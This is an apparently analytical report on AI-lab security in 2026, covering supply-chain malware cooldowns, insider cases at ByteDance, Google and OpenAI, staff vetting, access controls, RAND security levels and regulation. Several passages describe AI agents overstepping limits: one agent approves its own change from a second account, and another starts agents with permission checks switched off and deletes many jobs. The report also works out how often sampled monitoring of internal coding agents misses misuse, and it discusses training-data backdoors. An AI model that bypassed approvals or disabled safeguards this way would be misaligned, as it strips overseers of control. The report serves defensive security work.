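Waiting 12 hours before installing would have avoided every malicious release whose time online is known. ActiveState, which sells software for managing dependencies, also gives 12 hours for Axios. Waiting a full day leaves a sensible margin, because attackers often publish at night, when maintainers are asleep.

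These attacks were easier to find than most because they were noisy and targeted popular packages. Nesbitt reports that, of ten earlier attacks William Woodruff examined, eight lasted less than a week and two lasted longer. The fake Qwen2 model was available on Hugging Face for three days before researchers noticed it. A patient contributor like XZ Utils' Jia Tan can also hide malicious code for weeks. A one-day wait is an easy way to protect against the most common attacks, but it does little against an attacker who is also prepared to wait.

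A developer who runs an install command outside the project's folder may bypass the project's settings, so setting the wait for the whole machine is safer. This matters even more with agents that install packages all day. Nesbitt also found that Dependabot measures the age of ready-made GitHub steps from the commit date rather than the release date. Whoever makes the commit can choose its date, so an attacker could make new malware look months old.

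There is still little direct evidence on how well waiting works in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examined which popular projects had adopted the feature and how they configured it, but left its effectiveness to later research.

### Somebody has to install it first

If everyone waits a day before installing a newly released package, nobody may notice malware in it until the day is over. Paterson makes this objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, arguing that people who wait are safe only because others install the package immediately and are harmed. Paterson thinks it is wrong to recommend waiting as standard practice.

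According to a reply in the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, security companies say they find malicious packages by scanning them, before anybody falls victim. There is good evidence for this. Sonatype's tools blocked the March versions of LiteLLM within seconds. But a victim's frozen laptop led to the public warning about that attack, and users were the first to notice the Ultralytics miner. Datadog notes that scanners can find malware only if they have a rule for the signs it leaves. So if everyone waited to install new versions, some attacks would probably be discovered later, but waiting would still have some use.

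Paterson's alternative is better in principle. The registry itself would hold each new release for a few days before anyone could install it. During that time, scanners would examine the release and the maintainers would get a message that it was coming. In many of the 2026 attacks, the maintainers had not planned a release, so that message alone could have exposed the attack. Debian has used a similar system for decades. A new package normally waits 2 to 10 days in Debian's unstable version before it moves to the testing version.

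A registry would need staff to handle urgent exceptions, and an attacker who controls a maintainer's account could also try to answer the warning message. Paterson suggests that companies could pay for faster review. No major language registry has adopted such a queue for all releases, but a laboratory can already set its own installer to delay new releases. It can also reduce the free-riding by scanning them itself and reporting what it finds.

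### Urgent security fixes

Waiting to upgrade is dangerous when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers know about. The danger has grown because a published fix shows where the flaw was. LiteLLM opened its private registry for this reason, arguing that AI agents can help attackers turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded.

Most tools handle this by exempting security updates. According to GitHub, Dependabot proposes them immediately, while ordinary updates wait three days. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the version in use has a published security warning. With these exemptions, a company doesn't have to choose between the two risks for every package it uses.

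An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account could exploit an exemption by publishing a false warning about the old version and presenting malware as the fix. A laboratory should therefore have a person review each urgent update before it reaches machines with valuable credentials, and confirm the flaw through a source other than the project itself. Urgent updates are rare enough to make this practical.

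The attacks on LiteLLM and Axios make it harder to justify permanently exempting trusted packages from the waiting period for new releases. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a more careful approach in which a developer who needs a new version immediately has to name that exact version, and Cargo records the choice in the lock file. The package's next release still has to wait.

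## Insiders: sabotage at ByteDance, theft at Google and a hidden recorder at OpenAI

Signatures, attestations and waiting periods do little to stop a disloyal employee, who already has legitimate access. Details of three insider cases at large AI developers have become public. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. In January 2026 a jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing designs for the company's AI supercomputers. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room.

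### What ByteDance confirmed

In October 2024 a rumour spread on Chinese social media that an intern had wrecked a huge training run at ByteDance. The company confirmed in a statement that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with training for one of the team's research projects, and that it had dismissed him in August. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

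According to an internal notice that became public in November, the intern wrote and altered code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team divided its computing resources.

An anonymous account on GitHub alleged much more, which ByteDance has not confirmed. It described malicious code in saved checkpoints that ran when colleagues loaded them, changes to the team's copy of PyTorch, and jobs that stopped at random. It also claimed that the intern attended meetings where colleagues were trying to find the fault, then adjusted the attack to avoid their fixes. The checkpoint claim is technically plausible if the team saved its checkpoints as pickle files.

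The sabotage was rumoured to have affected 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated but published none of its own. In November it sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The sum is the best available indication of the cost, but a weak one, because a company suing a student may not ask for everything it lost.

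ByteDance accused Tian of denying responsibility and blaming other interns. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended, so the public account of what he did still comes mainly from his former employer. ByteDance had good reasons to give him access to its machines. A paper on image generation that he had led won a best-paper award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Why sabotage can pass for an ordinary bug

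Large training runs often fail. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 processors, or about 7.8 a day. It traced most to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Suppose a saboteur on such a cluster caused one extra crash a day. If ordinary crashes happen independently, the daily count typically varies by about three in either direction (√7.8 ≈ 2.8), so nobody would notice one more. Over the whole run, the saboteur would add 54 crashes to a total that normally varies by about 20 (√419 ≈ 20), which would stand out only to a team that already knew its normal crash rate.

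When a run crashes, the team knows something went wrong. Sabotage is harder to recognise when the run finishes normally but produces a slightly worse model. Most research ideas fail, so the researchers will probably conclude that this one did too and may abandon a good idea. Repeating the run may not reveal the sabotage, because results vary even between runs without tampering, and the second run may use the same altered library.

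Two simple checks would help. The cluster could compare the hashes of its installed libraries with an approved list before each job. The team could also run a small test job every day on the same hardware and software, using PyTorch's settings for repeatable results, and investigate any change in the result. The daily test would catch a crude change to a shared library, though not one that took effect only in large jobs.

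If the fault disappears when a colleague runs the same code in a fresh environment, something in the old environment caused it. An honest mistake is still the most likely explanation. But if the GitHub account is right about the meetings, a team that suspects sabotage should tell only a few people until it has preserved its logs.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In March 2024 a grand jury charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he had moved files to a personal account while secretly working for two technology companies in China.

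The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, including the design of its own AI chips and the system that coordinates thousands of them. The first indictment referred to more than 500 files, and a later one to more than 1,000.

According to the indictment, Ding spent about a year, starting in May 2022, copying text from Google's files into the Notes program on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored some transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like the original files.

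Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai and spent months in China while still employed by Google. In December 2023 a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on several days, which made it look as if he was at work in the United States.

Google first noticed a problem that month, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of his own company. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

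About 19 months had passed since the first upload, and Google had kept the necessary logs the whole time. The investigator who questioned Ding in early December could have found the earlier uploads by searching those logs instead of relying on his signed statement.

Prosecutors later expanded the charges, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage (stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to ten. His lawyers had argued that documents open to thousands of employees could not be trade secrets. The jury rejected this argument, but such wide access does make theft easier.

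### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Prosecutors allege that executives used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and business opportunities, according to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026).

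OpenAI confirmed the discovery in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), saying it had used its own models to study the device and work out that a particular employee had planted it. It reported him to the FBI and fired him. On 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

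No court has decided who planted the recorder, and Alfozan is presumed innocent. The room had no camera when somebody installed the device, on about 28 September. The case against him therefore rests on what he allegedly did before and afterwards:

- Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it.
- He used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.
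- On 5 October, after OpenAI had added a camera, he entered the room and looked behind the television.
- He left a bag in another room with his wallet, his identification and another recorder inside. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that this recorder was similar to the first.

This is strong circumstantial evidence. OpenAI had found the recorder behind the television five days before the footage of 5 October, although some later reports say that footage shows him planting the device.

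In a motion of 25 November, prosecutors wrote that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of them involving representatives of a foreign government. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that Alfozan allegedly had AI transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content. Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

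In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That may still be true, because recordings of meetings are none of these. But a company's strategy and unpublished research can be very valuable to a competitor even without the code.

### Suspicions about Saudi Arabia

Alfozan's motive is much less clear. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation, he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

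Either a spy or an engineer hoping to impress a future employer would want such information. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was complete.

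On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi government had offered to pay an unspecified share of his bail and had bought one-way tickets home for his wife and child. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan would pay $500,000 himself and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

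Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. These rulings concern whether he will stay for trial, so they are poor evidence of whether he is guilty.

### Earlier warnings from OpenAI's staff

Several former employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

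Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder.

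Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI doesn't dispute in its reply that many employees could read code they didn't need, and the TanStack worm had already shown the danger in May, when it reached internal repositories through two employees' computers. But tighter limits on code access would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room, so the staff warnings support a general complaint about priorities better than they explain this incident.

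### How the three cases compare

| | ByteDance | Google | OpenAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Disrupted training | Stolen technical documents | Recorded private meetings |
| Access | His own team's code and training jobs | Internal files and a company laptop | The building, but no right to use the room |
| Motive | A grievance over computing resources, according to ByteDance | His own company and a job in China | Unproven |
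| Time to detection | Probably under three months | About 19 months | About two days for the recorder |
| Missing control | Checks on changes to shared training code | An alarm for repeated uploads to a personal account | A restricted door and a camera |

ByteDance has not explained how the intern reached other people's jobs, so the missing control is an inference from the company's short description. The recorder at OpenAI stayed in place for two days, but if prosecutors are right about the dozens of other recordings, the eavesdropping went unnoticed for longer.

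Theft took the longest to discover, which makes sense because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company has to search its logs to detect it. People whose work keeps failing eventually notice sabotage, and a cleaner or technician can find a recorder by chance.

### The cases nobody hears about

**Public cases are a biased sample of insider attacks.** An attack becomes public only if the company detects it and somebody discloses it. ByteDance spoke up about its intern because of rumours, two months after the dismissal. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that workers at its data-labelling suppliers were misusing its models. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later. That attacker was an outsider, but a company has the same reasons to keep quiet about an employee.

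The people who get caught are also likely to be the careless ones. Ding appeared at a public investor event under his own name, and Alfozan allegedly went back to check behind the television. An engineer who memorised a design, or slipped one subtle error into a training script, would leave much less evidence. Companies may also have dismissed people for sabotage they could not prove.

Prosecutors' priorities affect the sample too. The case against Ding came through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the US government set up in 2023 to keep advanced technology away from hostile states. This helps explain why the best-documented American cases involve foreign connections, and it means they can't show what share of disloyal employees have such connections. A background check for foreign connections would have been irrelevant at ByteDance, where the alleged motive was a quarrel over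 computing time.

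## Vetting staff, limiting access and rating a laboratory's security

A laboratory can protect itself from disloyal staff by vetting people before and after it hires them, and by arranging its systems so that no single person can do much harm. American laboratories put more effort into vetting and monitoring in 2026, but that December people who knew their defences still rated OpenAI and Anthropic as unable to keep out a capable state.

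### What vetting involves

An ordinary employer confirms an applicant's identity, right to work, degrees and previous jobs, and often checks for a criminal record. A commercial screening firm can do most of this in a few days.

Vetting for a US government security clearance goes much further. Applicants list their homes, jobs, debts, foreign property and foreign contacts, and investigators may interview people who know them. Officials assess the results under 13 headings, which include foreign influence, financial problems and outside activities. They consider debt because someone who needs money is easier to bribe, and relatives abroad because a foreign government can threaten them. The government used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years, but it now continuously checks many records, such as arrests and bankruptcies.

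A laboratory can't get security clearances for its whole staff. The government grants them only for work that involves classified information and, with rare exceptions, only to citizens. Laboratories therefore have to build their own version of the clearance process.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises *Financial Times* reporting on these private arrangements. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and it has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI also divides its offices with turnstiles and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the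 company develops its most advanced models. These accounts don't reveal which records the companies check, how often they repeat the checks or how many people fail.

### Workers hired under false identities

North Korea sends thousands of programmers to look for remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. Most of their wages go to the government, and some of the workers also steal data. *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another large network, which the security company Nisos exposed in June 2026. Constantin reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", though the quoted passage doesn't name a country.

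KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, described in July 2024 how it had hired one of these workers. The applicant used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and got through four video interviews. The background check came back clean because it covered the real owner of the identity. KnowBe4 then posted a laptop to the address the new employee gave, and malware began loading on it almost as soon as it arrived. The company's security team noticed and cut the laptop off the same evening.

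The address was what investigators call a laptop farm, a house where an accomplice keeps many companies' computers running so that workers abroad can control them. An Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, ran one that helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

So it is useful to check whether the person on the screen owns the identity they claim, which a search of criminal records can't establish. An employer can meet the applicant in person, compare their face with an official document and hand over the laptop at the same meeting. It can also call former employers on phone numbers it has found itself. These steps are cheap and would defeat most schemes that depend on a worker who can't enter the country.

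An identity check doesn't protect against people who apply under their own names, as Linwei Ding at Google, the ByteDance intern and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI all did.

### Hiring former intelligence officers

Laboratories have also hired people to look for spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives counts of counterintelligence hires that Reuters compiled from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs:

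| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Revelio works largely from public profiles and job advertisements, so these figures are estimates. Some of the growth must also reflect how fast the companies are growing overall. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy, told Reuters there are not enough experienced people to meet demand.

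虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business report, describes OpenAI's opening for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would combine computer logs, door records and interviews, and would examine suppliers as well as staff. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for only three years' experience for a similar but more junior job.

Security staff usually have no power to overrule executives, who may be the most valuable targets in the company, according to 虎嗅网. Nvidia's chief executive lost his post in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board doesn't think anyone compromised company secrets, and China denies any espionage. Checks on new recruits don't give others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. Eric O'Neill, a former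 FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies need one.

### Five hostile insiders among 5,000 staff

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff and five of them are hostile insiders. It introduces a screen that catches 80 per cent of hostile people and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of loyal ones, which would be excellent performance. The result is:

- 5 × 0.80 = 4 hostile insiders flagged
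- 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100 loyal employees flagged
- 4 ÷ (4 + 100) ≈ 3.8 per cent of flagged people are hostile

Dismissing everyone the screen flagged would remove 25 loyal employees for each hostile one and leave one of the five insiders in place. Hostile insiders are so rare that a small error rate among loyal employees produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

Real screens are probably worse. In 2003 the US National Research Council did a similar calculation for the polygraph, or lie detector, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also implicate almost 1,600 innocent people.

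A second check on the 104 flagged people helps a good deal. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were independent, about three hostile insiders and two loyal employees would still be flagged. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A loyal employee whom the first check flagged for having a brother in Beijing could be flagged again for the same reason.

The laboratory can also screen fewer people. If only 50 employees can copy or alter the model's weights, the same screen wrongly flags about one of them, and an investigator has time to look into that case properly. A flag is still weak evidence against the person flagged, so it justifies a discreet enquiry and perhaps a temporary limit on access, but not dismissal.

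### Who receives the false alarms

False alarms would fall unevenly across the staff. Suppose half of the 5,000 employees have close ties abroad, and the screen wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the others. It would still wrongly flag about 100 people in total, but some 87 of them would have foreign ties.

This matters more in AI than in most industries. The research group MacroPolo studied leading researchers at American institutions who had papers at a major machine learning conference in 2022, and found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A laboratory that drove away people with Chinese connections would lose many of its best researchers, possibly to Chinese competitors.

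The arrest at OpenAI made suspicion of foreign staff more acceptable. Within a week, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a commentary on a conservative website, used the case to raise a question about foreign employees in general. The accused engineer has not been convicted, and one case is very poor evidence about other foreign employees.

American law limits how a company may act on such suspicions. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for jobs that legally require a security clearance. A separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over their citizenship status. Employers also need an applicant's written permission to order a background report, and must show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it.

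Export-control law restricts which foreign nationals may see certain technology, but it doesn't give employers a general licence to prefer citizens. Companies sometimes believe that national security overrides the rules against doing so. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum because it misread export-control law, though the department later dropped the case.

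Security specialists described by 虎嗅网 recommend checking a person's background, social life and finances, and even using polygraphs. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on applicants or staff, with narrow exceptions such as some investigations of a specific theft. The National Research Council's figures suggest that laboratories lose little by going without polygraphs.

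### Whether laboratories should copy government clearances

Supporters of clearance-style vetting can point out that leading laboratories now hold secrets that states want. Serious vetting makes it harder to place an agent, because a false history has to survive interviews with former colleagues and neighbours. Repeated review would also address a danger Anthropic raised in its filing, that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. An employee who has already disclosed a relative abroad has less to fear from reporting a threat against that relative.

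A yearly declaration of outside jobs, checked against public company records, might also have exposed Ding's work for Chinese companies months earlier, or at least given Google a false statement to act on.

The first argument against vetting is that the government's own vetting has failed. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow, and Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied files from the NSA. Vetting also works poorly against motives that arise later, such as the ByteDance intern's alleged grievance. And it can take months, during which a competitor can hire the candidate.

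Security investigations have also harmed innocent people. From 2018 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists with Chinese connections, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias.

On balance, a laboratory should verify everyone's identity and reserve deeper, repeated reviews for the few people who can copy weights, change training runs or approve releases. It should judge them on conduct, such as a hidden second job or unexplained downloads, because nationality is almost useless for judging an individual. This vetting would still miss some insider threats, so the laboratory also needs controls that work even when it has misjudged someone.

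### Controls that do not depend on judging character

Under least access, people and programs get only the permissions their work requires. The Next Web reports that contractors at Anthropic misused a key in 2026 that gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A key that worked only for the model the contractors were rating would have been of little use to them.

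Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before a sensitive action takes effect. If five of 5,000 employees are hostile and the system picks the approver at random, a hostile employee has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being assigned another hostile employee. The bigger danger is that a loyal colleague approves the request without checking it.

The system must also make sure that two different people are using the two accounts. After LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October, one attacker with two engineers' tokens could both start and approve a release. The AI agent that targeted an open-source project during a British government test similarly approved its own change from a second account, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A physical security key for each approver would make this much harder, because an attacker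 with a copied token would also need to press the button on the key.

Separating the people who write code from those who release it works in a similar way, because the author of a change can't publish it and the publisher can't alter the code during release. A laboratory could do the same with training data by having one person write examples and another decide which ones enter the training set. The separation fails if one administrator can switch it off, as at LiteLLM.

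Logging can shorten an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. Engineers should not be able to edit the logs of their own actions, and somebody has to read those logs. Google had the records of Ding's uploads for 19 months before it searched them.

Reviewing every action is often impractical, so companies inspect a sample. The same blogger reports that Anthropic's automated monitors examined 25 per cent of important actions by common coding agents inside the company, but 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. If each action had a 0.2 per cent chance of inspection, a misuse that took 100 actions would escape inspection 82 per cent of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 25 per cent, a misuse that took ten actions would escape about 6 per cent of the time.

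These controls have to cover employees' AI agents too. Anthropic disclosed that one employee, whose AI use it was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start others with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic thinks this was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A hostile employee could have given the same agents a worse task. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced wider monitoring of agents and controls against accidentally running them with weakened safeguards.

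The size of model weights also protects them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its systems for this reason. The limit doesn't protect a training method that fits on one page, or stop someone from altering the weights where they are stored.

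### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which has become the usual yardstick for a laboratory's security. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They include attacks through suppliers, bribery, extortion and placing an agent among the job applicants. It then defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably stop:

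| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an ordinary insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
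| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Requirements for staff and suppliers get stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. The two lowest levels generally call for good ordinary practice, such as security training and prompt updates. SL3 requires an insider-threat programme, access to the weights limited to a few people, and close scrutiny of software used with or near the weights. SL4 and SL5 require isolated networks, much stricter control of staff and suppliers, and hardware designed to keep the weights from leaving. RAND's researchers thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that a company would need help from national-security agencies to do so.

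The scale specifies which attackers a defence is meant to stop, so it is more precise than a phrase like "strong security". But it was designed around the theft of model weights, and a laboratory can protect those well while losing other things. The TanStack worm took credentials from OpenAI's code repositories, and a recorder in a conference room can capture conversations without any access to weights. A high rating also does not show that the training data is free of poisoning.

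### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

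The reviews are not public, so outsiders can't see which controls the companies lack. But the rating is believable, because Anthropic had said much the same about itself. In its August 2026 risk report, it described its current standard as a defence against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could withstand such attackers.

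Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies and because better models help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways of copying or misusing its models. Anthropic listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs that may run and security keys for staff. It blacked out its caveats about six of them and didn't reveal which six. The redactions are reasonable for a security document, but they prevent readers from judging how well the controls work in practice.

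The weakest part of the report concerns someone deliberately building harmful behaviour into a model, for example through poisoned data or a backdoor. Anthropic rates this risk as low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the argument is that planting a capable backdoor undetected is difficult and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe, because people generally act in their own interest. The post calls this reasoning unsatisfying.

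That criticism is fair. Hiding a backdoor from the company's own staff is hard, but the argument about motive is much weaker when the attacker is a state. A government might want a backdoor in a rival's model for ordinary strategic reasons, without intending any catastrophe. It could use a sophisticated insider to plant one, and Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover that kind of attacker.

### What stronger security costs in research speed

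Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models.

Security measures vary greatly in how much staff time they take. If 1,000 researchers each need three approvals a week and lose 20 minutes to each one, they lose 1,000 hours a week in total. That is the working time of 25 people, or 2.5 per cent of the group. Requiring approval only when someone touches weights or publishes a release would take far less time, because most researchers rarely do either.

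Isolation hinders research much more. Researchers on an isolated network can't install a new package when they need it, search the web from the same machine or use an outside service to examine their results. Dividing projects between closed groups may also lead one group to repeat another's mistakes. Isolation would hinder safety researchers too, since many of their experiments need direct access to a model's weights.

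A company that accepts these delays alone may fall behind one that doesn't, so every laboratory has a reason to wait for the others. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her argument is strong for SL4, where the delays are large and the benefit goes partly to the public. But laboratories can revoke leaked keys and check new employees' faces against their passports without a legal requirement.

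### What binds the laboratories

The most detailed promises are in the laboratories' own safety frameworks, which they can change. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company reworded its risk thresholds again in 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the company's board, can order an outside review of the risk report but had not done so for the August edition.

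The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code also calls for background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and for outside tests of security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies either way, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. The code does not require any particular RAND level, so a company can set itself a modest security goal.

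California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders or outsiders. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for breaking the law, including by not following their own published frameworks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help staff who, like those at OpenAI, think their managers are neglecting security. New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and both laws rely mainly on disclosure.

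The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. President Trump's order of June 2026 created no licensing system, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The order invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days, under conditions that include protection against insiders. Those conditions govern how the government handles the models and don't oblige companies to vet their own staff.

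On 29 September the White House issued another order and announced an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies promised independent audits and protection against unintended access to systems, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The audits could still be useful if the auditors test controls against insiders and publish what they find, but a company can leave the voluntary accord at any time.

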